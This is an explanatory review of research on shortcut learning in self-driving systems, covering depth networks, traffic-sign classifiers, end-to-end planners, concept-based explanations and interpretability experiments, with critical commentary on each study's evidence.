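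Newer depth models trained on varied images still have trouble when the camera changes. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (Nugent, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them on computer-generated scenes, changing one property at a time. Its measure of how much a model's errors vary was 0.55 for changes in focal length and 0.42 for camera roll, but only 0.18 for changes in lighting, even when these cast strong shadows. The scenes contained objects such as chairs, desks and cacti, and none were driving scenes.

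Vertical position also misleads vision-language models, the kind of model Waymo uses for hints about unusual situations. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (Zou and Marttinen, 2026) asked eleven of these models which of two objects in a picture was closer. In computer-generated scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 94.4% of the time when size and vertical position both agreed with the true order, but only 42.8% of the time when vertical position pointed the wrong way. The effect was smaller in real photographs, where the scores were 89.2% and 75.0%.

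Zou and Marttinen also trained a simple classifier on Qwen3-VL-8B's internal activity. In the computer-generated pictures with misleading vertical positions, the classifier identified the correct order 99.0% of the time, so the model had the information even though it mostly answered incorrectly. Because a model may not use a signal that a classifier can read, they amplified the signal inside the model, which raised the share of correct answers from 42.8% to 71.4%. In another model, Gemma-4-12B, the same treatment raised it only from 34.0% to 37.6%. At least for Qwen3-VL-8B, then, the failure resembles that of a planner that doesn't act on correct information from perception. From the answers alone, an experimenter might have concluded that the model couldn't tell which object was closer.

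### Traffic signs and their backgrounds

Sielemann, Barner and colleagues ran an experiment much like the invented example of signs in fields and among buildings in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (2025). They generated six sets of artificial images of German traffic signs, each with 82 kinds of sign, 41,000 training images and 49,200 test images. In three of the sets, each sign appeared where the German traffic code makes it most likely, so wildlife warnings had natural backgrounds and warnings about children had urban ones. In the other three, the backgrounds were random. Within each group of three, the sets differed in camera variation, from a straight frontal view to widely varying angles.

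They trained three image networks on each set: ResNet50 and two sizes of a newer design called ConvNeXt. The table gives each network's accuracy on frontal views at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

| Network | Training backgrounds | Tested on random backgrounds | Tested on likely backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | Random | 99.83% | 99.88% |
| ConvNeXt-Small | Likely | 99.80% | 99.89% |
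| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Random | 99.80% | 99.85% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Likely | 99.75% | 99.86% |
| ResNet50 | Random | 99.77% | 99.81% |
| ResNet50 | Likely | 99.74% | 99.83% |

The networks picked up the background cue, but the effect was tiny. Across all camera settings, networks trained on likely backgrounds consistently beat the others when tested on likely backgrounds, and in 16 of 18 comparisons the worst result came from training on likely backgrounds and testing on random ones. The largest drop, for ConvNeXt-Tiny, was 0.11 percentage points, or roughly 54 more misread signs out of 49,200. About half of that drop may be unrelated to what the network learned about backgrounds, since the version trained on random backgrounds also did 0.05 points worse on the random test set.

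One likely reason is that the networks could read more than 99% of the signs, so the background could add little. In the invented example, the background was useful because glare or distance made a fifth of the signs hard to read. The background was also a weak cue here, because knowing whether the setting is town or country isn't enough to identify one of 82 signs. Sielemann and colleagues suggest adding rain, snow, fog and more obstructions to the images, which might show larger differences.

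### What saliency maps can show

The traffic-sign experiment was mainly meant to test saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer. Engineers often assume that a sound classifier's map will highlight the object and that a highlighted background indicates a shortcut. Sielemann and colleagues knew where the sign was in every image, so they could calculate how much of each map's weight fell on it.

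The maps were made with two common methods. Kernel SHAP, which is related to LIME, blanks out many combinations of image patches and works out how much each patch contributed to the network's answer. GradCAM uses the network's internal activity and gradients, which indicate how strongly the answer responds to each part of that activity. In the Kernel SHAP maps, training on likely backgrounds usually shifted attention slightly toward the background. For ConvNeXt-Small on frontal views, the share of weight on the sign fell from 66% to 63%.

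Changing the task had a larger effect. Sielemann and colleagues trained further networks on signs of only one shape. For ConvNeXt-Small, the share of weight on triangular signs rose from 58% to 66%. Their explanation is that looking at the boundary between sign and background helps a network tell triangles from circles and rectangles, but is no longer useful when every sign is a triangle. That is plausible, but the single-shape networks also had only 25 kinds of sign to tell apart instead of 82, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

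On either explanation, a map that highlights the background can't by itself show that a network has learned badly. The network may be using the trees behind the sign or the sign's outline, which is part of what defines a warning sign. The Kernel SHAP maps were also coarse, dividing each image into a seven-by-seven grid, so a square at the edge of a sign could contain both sign and background.

The two methods also disagreed in some cases. For ConvNeXt-Small on frontal views, GradCAM put more weight on the sign when the network was trained on likely backgrounds (59%) than when it was trained on random ones (55%), while Kernel SHAP showed the opposite for the same pair of networks.

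Saliency maps are more useful for suggesting hypotheses to test. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) noticed that many ImageNet photographs of cardboard boxes carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and saliency maps showed a standard network, ResNet-50, focusing on it. They confirmed that the network relied on the watermark by adding a similar one to every image in ImageNet's validation set. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while accuracy on cardboard boxes rose by 40 percentage points.

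### Vehicles in unfamiliar surroundings

The traffic-sign networks received images in which the sign was already the subject. A detector has to find the objects in a scene before it can label them, and changing the surroundings does much more damage. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) took everyday photographs of single objects, including vehicles, animals and furniture, and moved the objects onto other natural backgrounds. Across five detectors, missed objects rose by 90% to 227%. False alarms fell by 33% to 61%, so the detectors were mostly overlooking objects, which is usually the more dangerous mistake on a road. The standard summary score kept 78% to 93% of its normal value, which hid much of this change.

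Some of the harm may come from the new scenery itself, if it makes objects harder to pick out. Backgrounds of plain colour, smooth gradients or blurry noise, which remove the familiar context without adding a new one, increased misses by only 13% to 32% on average. Zlotnikov and colleagues used a different selection of images for those tests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The detectors did best with backgrounds that were moderately typical for the object, and worse with very typical or very atypical ones. The same pattern appeared in unaltered photographs, so the editing alone is unlikely to explain it.

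Surroundings can also make a network detect a car that isn't there. In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 to classify whether street scenes from a public Audi dataset contained a car, and it reached 97.5% accuracy. They also trained a more transparent network that adds up evidence from small patches, to see how strongly each patch counted towards "car". They then picked out the patches that counted most but contained no part of a car, according to the dataset's detailed labels. These included pieces of buildings, plants, a kerb and some rubbish bins. In one case, the network mistook a building's windows for part of a car.

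Rosenzweig and colleagues then tested whether the same patches would fool the ResNet-50 by copying each patch to 198 positions within its own image, one at a time. The share of car-free images that the ResNet-50 wrongly labelled "car" rose from 10% to 20%. Random car-free patches fooled it much less often, as did the chosen patches when their pixels were shuffled or replaced with an average colour. So the edges left by pasting explain only a small part of the effect. Patches fooled the ResNet-50 most easily in the lower part of the image, where cars usually are.

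The patches could have worked for two reasons. A building's windows may look like a car's windows at a resolution of 100 by 160 pixels, which would make the mistake a recognition error. A kerb doesn't look like a car but often has one parked beside it, so relying on it would be a shortcut based on context. The experiment shows that the patches influence the answer but doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The 20% figure comes from images that the experimenters selected because they contained such patches, so it is weak evidence of how often the network would go wrong on an ordinary street.

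### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars to test how networks behave when more than one shortcut is available. The task is to classify cars as "urban" types, such as saloons and hatchbacks, or "country" types, such as trucks and vans. Each image is a composite of a car, a background and another object. In training, urban cars appear against an urban background 95% of the time and with an urban object, such as a fire hydrant, 95% of the time. Country cars appear on country roads and with animals such as cows at the same rates. Neither cue matches the car type in only 0.25% of the training images.

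A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way scored 97.6% on images with the same mix. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 percentage points when only the background was atypical and by 11.2 points when only the object was. When both were atypical, it fell by 69.2 points to about 28%, which is worse than guessing. Changing one cue at a time would have revealed only the two smaller drops.

Several methods try to stop a network from using a shortcut if someone has labelled it in the training images. When Li and colleagues gave these methods labels for the objects but not the backgrounds, the networks relied less on the objects and more on the backgrounds. The effect was largest with a method that discards training images until each type of car appears equally often with each type of object. The penalty for an atypical object disappeared, but the penalty for an atypical background rose from 15.4 points to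 60.2. When the methods had labels for only the backgrounds, the networks relied more on the objects.

The background penalty probably grew because the methods broke the link between cars and objects but left the link between cars and backgrounds intact, so the background became the easiest reliable cue. The discarding method also throws away most of the data, which could have made the penalty worse, but two methods that keep all the images still at least doubled it. When the methods had labels for both cues, they could reduce both penalties, usually with some loss of ordinary accuracy. Li and colleagues also designed a method that requires knowing only what kinds of shortcut to expect. It cut the penalty for two atypical cues from 69.2 points to 5.9, with an ordinary accuracy of 96.7%.

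UrbanCars is artificial, with large pasted objects and deliberately chosen correlations. A more recent synthetic dataset, in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), pairs four types of vehicle with four settings and changes the pairings at test time. Most standard methods for resisting shortcuts failed on it almost completely. The methods that did well separated the vehicle from its background, which is easier with one known distraction than in a real street scene, where almost anything could be a cue.

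For driving, UrbanCars is mostly a lesson about repairs. If engineers find that a detector relies on the shadow under a car and retrain it to ignore shadows, a good result on cars without shadows doesn't show that the detector now relies on the car itself. It may be using number plates or the lane markings on either side instead. The engineers would also need to repeat the earlier tests for other cues and combinations of cues.

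### Unfamiliar cues and bad ones

These experiments found that networks use several cues that people might not expect, but being unexpected doesn't make a cue a shortcut. *DepthCues* (2024), a benchmark for large vision models, lists vertical position, for example, among six cues that people use to judge depth, along with size, perspective and shadow. The four networks differed from people in not using size.

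Judging distance by size can also cause dangerous errors. A network that assumed every pedestrian was 1.7 metres tall would place a 1.1-metre child standing 10 metres away at more than 15 metres. *GVDepth* (2024) points out that size works only if the network knows how big objects really are, which varies from place to place, and that vertical position works only if the camera is accurately calibrated. Vertical position can also give the distance to something that never appeared in training, because it doesn't depend on knowing what the object is. *GenDepth* (2023), which aims to make depth networks work with many different cameras, argues that ignoring vertical position would be "both impossible and undesirable".

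A cue is a shortcut only if it fails somewhere the intended rule would still work, so whether it counts as one can depend on where the network will be used. For a car with a fixed camera on flat roads, an object's vertical position in the image is a reliable cue. If the manufacturer puts the same network in a lorry without retraining it, that cue becomes a shortcut. Many image networks rely more on texture than on shape, which raises a similar question because texture is often a good guide to what something is.

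MonoDepth's reliance on shadows is harder to defend. A fridge on the road is just as solid without a shadow, and a car should not treat it as empty road. MonoDepth had no explicit "obstacle" category, but its maps do separate upright objects from the road. That separation matched the intended one in training only because the objects there nearly always had shadows. This fits the definition of concept misgeneralization, as does the behavior of the UrbanCars classifier, whose answers followed the scenery more than the car when the two indicated different answers.

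The traffic signs are somewhere in between. The background is a legitimate clue to a half-hidden sign, as it would be for a human driver, and it works because of the German traffic code. It becomes a problem if the network relies on it instead of a sign it could have read, but the small losses in that experiment suggest this rarely happened.

### From laboratory networks to commercial cars

None of these experiments tested the perception system of a commercial driverless car. MonoDepth and ResNet-50 are old and small by current standards, and most of the tests gave a network one still picture. A commercial system usually has several cameras and a continuous stream of images, so it can also use motion. If it has lidar, it can measure the distance to a fridge directly, whether or not the fridge has a shadow.

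*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), by engineers at the car supplier Bosch, follows the international safety standard ISO 21448 in describing how a flawed network can lead to dangerous driving. A weakness in the network has no effect until some condition triggers it and causes a wrong output, which may or may not make the car behave dangerously. In one of the paper's examples, a network mistakes an unfamiliar sign for another that also requires the car to stop, so the car stops and the error causes no harm.

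Laboratory experiments mostly concern the first half of that chain. The fridge test found a weakness and a condition that triggers it. Whether a car with that weakness would hit the fridge depends on its other sensors, how it combines their data, and how its planner uses the result. The planner may also have its own shortcuts, such as relying on the car's current speed.

Abrecht and colleagues note that engineers usually need a concrete system to evaluate a remedy, and can't reuse the remedy elsewhere without adapting it. Similarly, MonoDepth's need for a shadow doesn't show that any particular car's network needs one. Even copies of one network that differ only in their random seeds can rely on a cue to different degrees, as D'Amour and colleagues found for associations between gender and professions.

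The methods carry over to other systems better than the results do. A company could paste shrunken cars into its own recordings, raise its cameras in simulation or paint out the shadows under parked vehicles. Outsiders can do less. Rosenzweig and colleagues designed their patch method partly for auditors and regulators who can't look inside a network, but the method still requires the network's training data and the ability to run the network on altered images.

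## Experiments on the software that decides how to drive

Most planners learn by copying human drivers, but a recording shows what the driver did, not why. Suppose the recording includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model can predict braking very well from that light, because a driver who is braking in one frame is usually still braking in the next. But braking is what turns the light on. When the model drives by itself, the light comes on only after the model has braked, so it cannot prompt the model to start braking.

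*Causal confusion* occurs when an imitator bases its actions on something that accompanies the expert's actions instead of on what causes them. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described it in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). According to *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), imitators in that work relied on effects of the expert's actions, such as a brake light, and could perform worse in new conditions when given more information.

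Causal confusion is a form of shortcut learning, since the light predicts the driver's actions in any new recording and fails only when no human is driving. It can also do more damage than a classifier's shortcut, because a planner's mistake changes its later inputs, while a classifier's mistake has no effect on the next photograph. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a planner relies on its own past motion, a small departure from the human path feeds back into its input and grows.

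### Driving by the speedometer

*Ego status* is the car's own speed, acceleration and steering, which many driving models receive as input. It can mislead a planner in much the same way as the brake light. A car travelling at 10 metres per second will move about 30 metres in three seconds unless the driver brakes, accelerates or steers. If the driver accelerates gently, at 0.2 metres per second squared, a planner that assumes constant speed will underestimate the distance by only 0.9 metres.

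That looks like good planning in an *open-loop* test, which compares the planned path with a human driver's recorded path. In a *closed-loop* test, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and has to deal with the results of its own decisions. Many researchers rely on open-loop tests with nuScenes, a public collection of city driving in which the car goes straight in about 75% of scenes.

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, cite two papers for the finding that models can get competitive results on such a test from ego status and navigation signals alone: *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai and colleagues, 2023) and *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Zhiqi Li and colleagues, 2024). According to Guo and colleagues, the 2024 paper also found that removing a planner's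 perception input left its scores almost unchanged.

A blind model that does well proves that the test doesn't require sight, but not that every planner with cameras fails to use them. A more direct experiment is to give a planner a false speed and leave the images unchanged. Tang, Feng and colleagues did this with VAD, a widely used end-to-end planner, in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2026). They also tested their own redesign, AdaptiveAD, which makes one plan from a scene description without ego status and another mainly from ego status, then learns how to combine the two. The table shows each planner's average distance from the human path on nuScenes and its driving score in the Bench2Drive closed-loop simulator, where a higher score is better.

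| Speed reading | VAD, distance | AdaptiveAD, distance | VAD, simulator score | AdaptiveAD, simulator score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 m | 0.47 m | 44.4 | 49.5 |
| Half the true speed | 3.05 m | 2.41 m | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 3.22 m | 2.74 m | 22.8 | 29.9 |
| Zero | 5.54 m | 4.08 m | 14.6 | 19.9 |
| 100 metres per second | 14.93 m | 5.06 m | 6.1 | 9.4 |

VAD uses two seconds of past data, so it had some way to detect that the car was moving even when the speed reading was wrong. It evidently gave more weight to the reading than to this other evidence of motion.

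AdaptiveAD's redesign helped at every setting, and most when the speed reading was absurd, but the system still depended heavily on speed. With a reading of zero, its error rose to almost nine times normal, and VAD's rose by a similar factor. In the simulator, the same reading left VAD with 33% of its normal score and AdaptiveAD with 40%.

The two tests also differ in how much a wrong speed reading affects the result. Halving the reading multiplied VAD's open-loop error by five but lowered its simulator score by only 7%. A likely reason is that a plan covering too little ground counts as a large error when compared with a recording, whereas a car following that plan in the simulator just drives more slowly and can replan a moment later.

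A planner needs some idea of how fast the car is moving to choose a feasible path, so using speed becomes a shortcut only when it replaces information about the road. One of Tang and colleagues' intermediate results suggests that this was happening. When they separated the two plans, before adding their other improvements, the average error, measured as distance from the human path, rose from 0.57 to 0.62 metres, while the collision rate fell from 0.22% to 0.15%. The difference in collisions probably reflects only a few plans. Still, anyone choosing the version with the lower error would have picked the one that collided more.

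### Steering for the next point

A planner also needs to know where to go, and the form of that instruction can create a shortcut. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) compared versions of the driving model TransFuser trained with two forms of instruction, using CARLA, a simulator for closed-loop tests. One form was a command, such as to turn right at the next intersection. The other was a series of target points, map coordinates in the middle of the lane about 30 metres apart on average.

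With commands, TransFuser completed 56% of its routes on average and left the route 0.86 times per kilometre. With target points, it completed 84% and never left the route. To find out how the points helped, the researchers forced the car out of its lane, a situation that wasn't in its training data. The planned path bent towards the nearest target point. In training, the expert had always driven through the target points, so heading for the next one worked as well as following the road. Heading for the points also brought the car back to the middle of the lane every 30 metres or so, which corrected its steering errors.

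The rule failed when the next point was far away and beyond a bend. TransFuser and TCP, another leading model, then steered straight toward the point, cut the corner and drove into the oncoming lane.

TransFuser's failure is easier to diagnose than most because the model also outputs a map of the road around the car. The map was quite accurate while the planned path cut across the corner. The model therefore had information about where the road went, but the part that chose the path didn't follow it, which is closer to ignoring a category than to having a wrong one.

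TransFuser averages its description of the surroundings into a single summary, which discards much of the information about where things are. Jaeger and colleagues suspected this step was a problem and replaced it with one that keeps positions. Route completion rose from 84% to 93%, and collisions with fixed objects such as poles fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from shifted and rotated cameras, so that the model could practise recovering from steering errors, lowered collisions to 0.10. Both changes left the target points in place. The first change made the road layout easier for the planner to use, which fits the finding by Hermann and colleagues that a cue's influence depends partly on how easily a network can extract it.

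The same paper shows that a driving model can slow down because it is unsure which speed to choose. The expert that TransFuser copied always aimed for one of four speeds: 29, 18, 7 or 0 kilometres per hour. TransFuser planned speeds anywhere from 0 to 29, because it had learned to average the possible speeds when it was uncertain. In one example, the car was already going slowly enough to stop in time when a cyclist cut in front of it. When a version of the model always chose the single most likely speed, collisions with vehicles rose from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre. They fell to 0.83 when the model averaged the four speeds, weighted by probability. The car's apparent caution came partly from this averaging, so stopping for the cyclist is weak evidence that it had recognised a cyclist as something to stop for.

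### Which road users affect the plan

Experimenters can easily change speed and target points because they are separate inputs, but cues within the scene are harder to isolate. The *CausalVAD* paper by Tang and colleagues gives the example of a planner trained on recordings in which other vehicles brake mostly at junctions. Such a planner may learn to slow down at junctions, even empty ones, and react sluggishly to a vehicle that brakes elsewhere.

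CausalVAD tries to prevent this with a standard formula from the study of causes, called backdoor adjustment. If *S* is the scene feature of interest, *Y* the driving decision and *z* the context, the formula is

*P*(*Y* | do(*S*)) = Σ *P*(*Y* | *S*, *z*) × *P*(*z*), summed over all contexts *z*.

The left side is the probability of the decision if someone made *S* happen, rather than just observed it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers brake for a slowing vehicle 95% of the time at junctions and 60% of the time elsewhere. If 80% of slowing vehicles are at junctions, drivers in the recordings brake for 88% of them. But if the car spends only 20% of its time at junctions, the adjusted figure is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%. The 21-point difference comes from where vehicles tend to slow down.

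Nobody can list every context in real driving, so CausalVAD groups the internal states of a trained VAD model into typical contexts. It then trains a new model with added parts that subtract what those contexts predict. The paper reports better accuracy and more resistance to misleading input. But because the contexts come from VAD, the method may miss distinctions that VAD never learned to make.

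Guo and colleagues raise the more basic problem that recordings can't be used to tell a misleading cue from the real reason for an action if the two always occur together. The same problem made the CoinRun agent's goal ambiguous. Guo and colleagues therefore judge each road user by an outside standard, a formula that uses position, speed, type and detection confidence to estimate whether the road user could affect the car's path at all. They then remove objects from the planner's input one at a time and measure how much the plan changes. If removing an object changes the plan a lot even though the object couldn't physically matter, they count this as a sign of spurious reliance.

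They first tried the method on a simple artificial planner they had built to brake for mailboxes everywhere and for billboards in sunny weather. Of the objects the method flagged as spurious, 95% were, and it found 89% of all the spurious objects. Flagging every object that influenced the planner found slightly more of the spurious ones, but only 34% of those flags were correct, because real hazards also influence the planner.

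Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a public end-to-end planner, on 81 nuScenes frames containing 4,016 detected road users. Removing a relevant road user changed the plan by 0.046 on average, on a relative scale, and removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.005, so the plan depended mostly on relevant road users. But removing the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average, and they conclude that the planner sometimes relies on an irrelevant object as heavily as on a relevant one.

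That comparison overstates the problem. Each frame had about 50 detected road users, most of them irrelevant, and the largest of many small effects will be well above average even if the variation is mostly noise. The label "irrelevant" is also debatable. The formula gives a low score to an object at the side of the road, though a careful driver might slow down for a parked van with someone behind it. It also lowers the score of any object the detector was unsure about.

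The attempted repair is also inconclusive. When the researchers hid the flagged objects from SparseDrive, a measure of the plan's stability rose from 0.887 to 0.896, while the average distance from the human path grew from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. They take the small change in distance as evidence that the distance measure can't detect spurious reliance. However, the improvement in stability was even smaller, and they acknowledge that it is an upper bound, because the formula used to test stability had also helped to choose which objects to hide. Some of the hidden objects may have been useful to the planner.

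### Explanations in words

Vision-language models can give reasons for their driving decisions, which might make it easier to find the cues they use. Oh and Lee tested whether those reasons depend on what is in the video. They trained five small public models, with roughly one to seven billion parameters, on dashcam videos, some of which showed accidents. Each model had to determine whether there was an accident and whether the car with the dashcam was involved, describe the scene, and choose between stopping, slowing down and maintaining speed. They also trained one version of each model to reason counterfactually before choosing, by explaining what would have prevented the accident.

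The researchers then hid either the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or some background in the video before the collision, and checked whether the decision changed. People changed their decisions much more often when the cause was hidden than when something else was. Most of the models, including Qwen2.5-VL-3B, did not.

| Hidden part of the video | Decisions changed, without counterfactual reasoning | Decisions changed, with counterfactual reasoning |
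|---|---|---|
| Cause of the accident | 45.7% | 52.4% |
| Irrelevant object | 45.7% | 54.6% |
| Background | 45.8% | 51.9% |

A model whose decision flips about half the time when only some background disappears is also so unstable that a modest sensitivity to the cause could be masked. Another model, InternVL2-2B, did show a slight difference. With counterfactual reasoning, it changed its decision 45.1% of the time when the cause disappeared and 40.4% of the time when an irrelevant object did. A second measurement supports the main result, though. Oh and Lee estimated which parts of the image influenced the models' words and found that these parts overlapped little with the object that caused the accident, whether or not the model had learned to reason counterfactually.

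Learning to reason changed how the models drove, mainly by making them more cautious. On videos of normal driving, Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose to stop or slow down 25% of the time without counterfactual reasoning and 69% of the time with it. This made it look better on accidents, since it correctly chose to stop in 46% of the cases that called for it, up from 22%. But it correctly kept its speed in 45% of cases, down from 59%.

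The researchers call the reasoning a linguistic shortcut, meaning that the text shifts the decision without any link to the visual evidence. Part of their evidence is that models trained to reason assigned the correct answer a lower probability when the reasoning was missing. The probability could also have dropped just because the answer was no longer in the format the models had learned. When the researchers added text to videos of normal driving, the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B stopped or slowed down more often with neutral text (79%) than with text about hazards (72%). This contradicts the simplest version of the idea, that words about danger make a model brake.

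A model's caution can be mistaken for better planning. Using a nuScenes-based dataset from earlier work, Oh and Lee looked at cases in which the human driver had moved at least 0.3 metres sideways. A model trained without counterfactual reasoning moved that far in 17.9% of these cases, and one trained with it did so in 6.0%. Because most nuScenes driving is straight, a model that seldom turns can still have a low average error, which Oh and Lee suggest may explain some of the gains that other researchers have credited to reasoning. They also cite CausalDriveBench, a 2026 benchmark that found no correlation between how well driving models answered questions about causes and how accurately they planned.

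In these experiments, the models' fluent explanations depended very little on the part of the scene that mattered. But the models were small, and they had learned to reason from text that was not linked to particular parts of the image. Larger models, or models trained to make that link, might behave differently.

### A planner rebuilt around named concepts

Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional took another approach, the concept-wrapper network (CW-Net), in which the explanation is part of the decision. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) described it in a preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the final version in September 2026.

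The original planner had learned from 80 hours of expert human driving. It proposes several paths and combines each one with a description of the scene to produce a list of numbers *z*. A final layer *R* uses *z* to estimate how human-like the path is, and the car follows the path with the highest score *R*(*z*).

CW-Net replaces the final layer with two new ones. The first, *C*, turns *z* into probabilities for named concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second, *R*′, scores the path using only those probabilities, so the new score is

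*R*′(*C*(*z*)).

The researchers trained *C* on labelled driving situations and *R*′ to choose the same paths as the original planner, and left everything else unchanged. In simulation, the rebuilt planner performed within 1% of the original on every measure. Kenny and colleagues call the explanations "causally faithful" because the score depends only on the concept probabilities.

Researchers installed CW-Net in a real self-driving car and tested it on a closed course or private lot. An experienced safety driver could see the concept probabilities on a screen. In one test, the car kept stopping shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was causing the stops, but the probability of "close to another vehicle" was high. When the driver moved the car further from parked cars, the probability fell and the car set off.

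At another spot, the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The screen showed that the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. The team removed the cone and repeated the test, and the car stopped in the same place again, with a similar pattern of speeds and probabilities.

The third test involved a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. As the driver noticed this, they grew more careful and began switching on self-driving mode at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the perception module had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and separate rule-based safety systems overrode it and stopped the car.

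An online study with 120 participants then tested whether the explanations would help other people. Participants followed the three situations, and one group received CW-Net's explanations while the other received generic ones. Both groups then rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first impression. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones, a large difference (1.58 standard deviations). MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, an account of the *Nature* version, describes online studies that used real driving situations from Las Vegas and had similar results.

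The cone test is good evidence that the driver was wrong, because the car stopped without the cone, but it is much weaker evidence about what made the car stop. Removing the cone ruled out one cause and left everything else at that location unchanged, including the road layout. The planner also didn't receive camera images. It worked from the perception module's symbolic description of the scene, which included road users, a map and a route. So the test can't show that the car detected something that looked like a vehicle. The perception module may have reported an object that wasn't there, or the planner may have responded to some other feature of a correct description.

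How much a concept's name reveals depends on how well the classifier applies it. In the preprint, the classifier's average accuracy on new data was 54%. It found 77% of the situations to which a concept applied (its recall), but only 23% of its detections were correct (its precision). If 100 out of 1,000 scenes involved a stopped vehicle ahead, a classifier with those figures would find 77 of them and raise about 258 false alarms. These are averages, and the classifier may have done better or worse on "approaching stopped vehicle", but at that precision it would often detect a stopped vehicle where there was none. MIT News reports that the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled scenes and that this lets it identify concepts accurately in many settings. That is hard to reconcile with the preprint's precision unless the later classifier was much better.

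The car drove almost exactly as before, even though every decision had to pass through the classifier's concept probabilities, which were often wrong. This suggests that the probabilities carried information beyond what their names describe. The value called "approaching stopped vehicle" might track something like "situations in which drivers slow down". It might even reflect the proposed path, because the classifier's input combines the scene with the path, and a path that slows to a halt resembles those drivers take behind stopped vehicles. In either case, the explanation would be faithful, in that the value affected the choice, but misleading about what the value meant. A more direct test would be to hold that value at zero and see whether the car drives on.

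The cyclist test is even weaker evidence about whether the planner had the right concept, since a planner without suitable inputs for cyclists can't apply the concept well or badly. It mainly shows that good behaviour can be misleading too. A car that stops for a cyclist every time appears to recognise cyclists, but here the planner took no account of them. The low probability on the screen was a useful warning that the driver did not get from the car's behaviour.

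### Reading features out of a driving model

CW-Net's output is limited to concepts that its designers named. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) looked for the concepts that an already trained model had developed by itself. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of features, only some of which are active at a time. They interpreted features by looking at the scenes that activated them most strongly. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour.

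One of the models Motzkus and Bernhard studied, GTRS, gives each possible path separate scores for things like avoiding collisions, making progress and obeying traffic lights. They replaced individual features with their average values to see which scores changed. A feature for a car close ahead affected the collision scores, as expected, but it also affected the traffic-light score. They suggest that the model learned to treat a close car ahead as a sign of a traffic light because cars often bunch up at lights.

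This is a plausible shortcut, and changing the feature inside the model is better evidence than a correlation. But the researchers named the feature by interpreting the scenes that activated it most, and those scenes may also have contained junctions or brake lights. Even if the name is right, using the feature may not be a shortcut, because human drivers also take a queue as a sign that the light ahead may be red. It would be a shortcut if the car ahead outweighed a visible light in the model's decision, for example if the model followed another car through a red light. The circuit analysis doesn't show whether GTRS does that.

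The researchers also switched off three features that seemed to lower several scores. The model's overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593. Adding the autoencoder had lowered that score from 0.524 to 0.496, so the gain over the original model was 0.069. The score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875, and the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972. The progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538 because the model now chose slower, more moderate paths.

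The experiment shows that the three features affected the driving, but not that they represented mistaken concepts. The researchers chose the features for their effects on the scores, without first establishing what they represented. The features may have encoded something reasonable, such as an open road ahead, and the rest of the model may have responded to it with overly aggressive driving.

In iPad, the other model they studied, Motzkus and Bernhard found that removing the rear-facing camera didn't change the activity of any feature, so the model seemed not to use that camera at all. A planner like that could do well on its benchmark and still take no account of a car coming up fast from behind.

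## Failures of cars on public roads

A failure on a public road usually happens only once, so the people who see it have to guess the cause, and they can easily guess wrong. One safety driver blamed a traffic cone for stops that continued after researchers removed the cone. It is therefore worth asking of each report whether anyone identified the cue that triggered the failure, whether anyone varied that cue and, if so, whether the car behaved differently, and whether the maker or an investigator disclosed the cause.

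The evidence from a case can be strong on one question and weak on another. For example, outsiders can show that a cue affects a car's behavior without knowing how the software uses it. When a company names the cause of a failure, it can do so without publishing any test of that cause.

### The moon, a load of traffic lights and pictures of stop signs

The failures that people most often cite as shortcuts involve Teslas and are recorded mainly in short videos. In July 2021 a driver posted footage of a Tesla's screen repeatedly showing a yellow traffic light while a low, yellowish moon was visible over the road ahead. The driver said the car kept trying to slow down. The trade publication Semiconductor Engineering repeats the story in one sentence, without naming the make or a source. The same article includes a Siemens executive's anecdotes about a car that mistook a multi-storey car park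 for a heap of crashed vehicles and another that drove off an open drawbridge. It gives no date, place or manufacturer for either.

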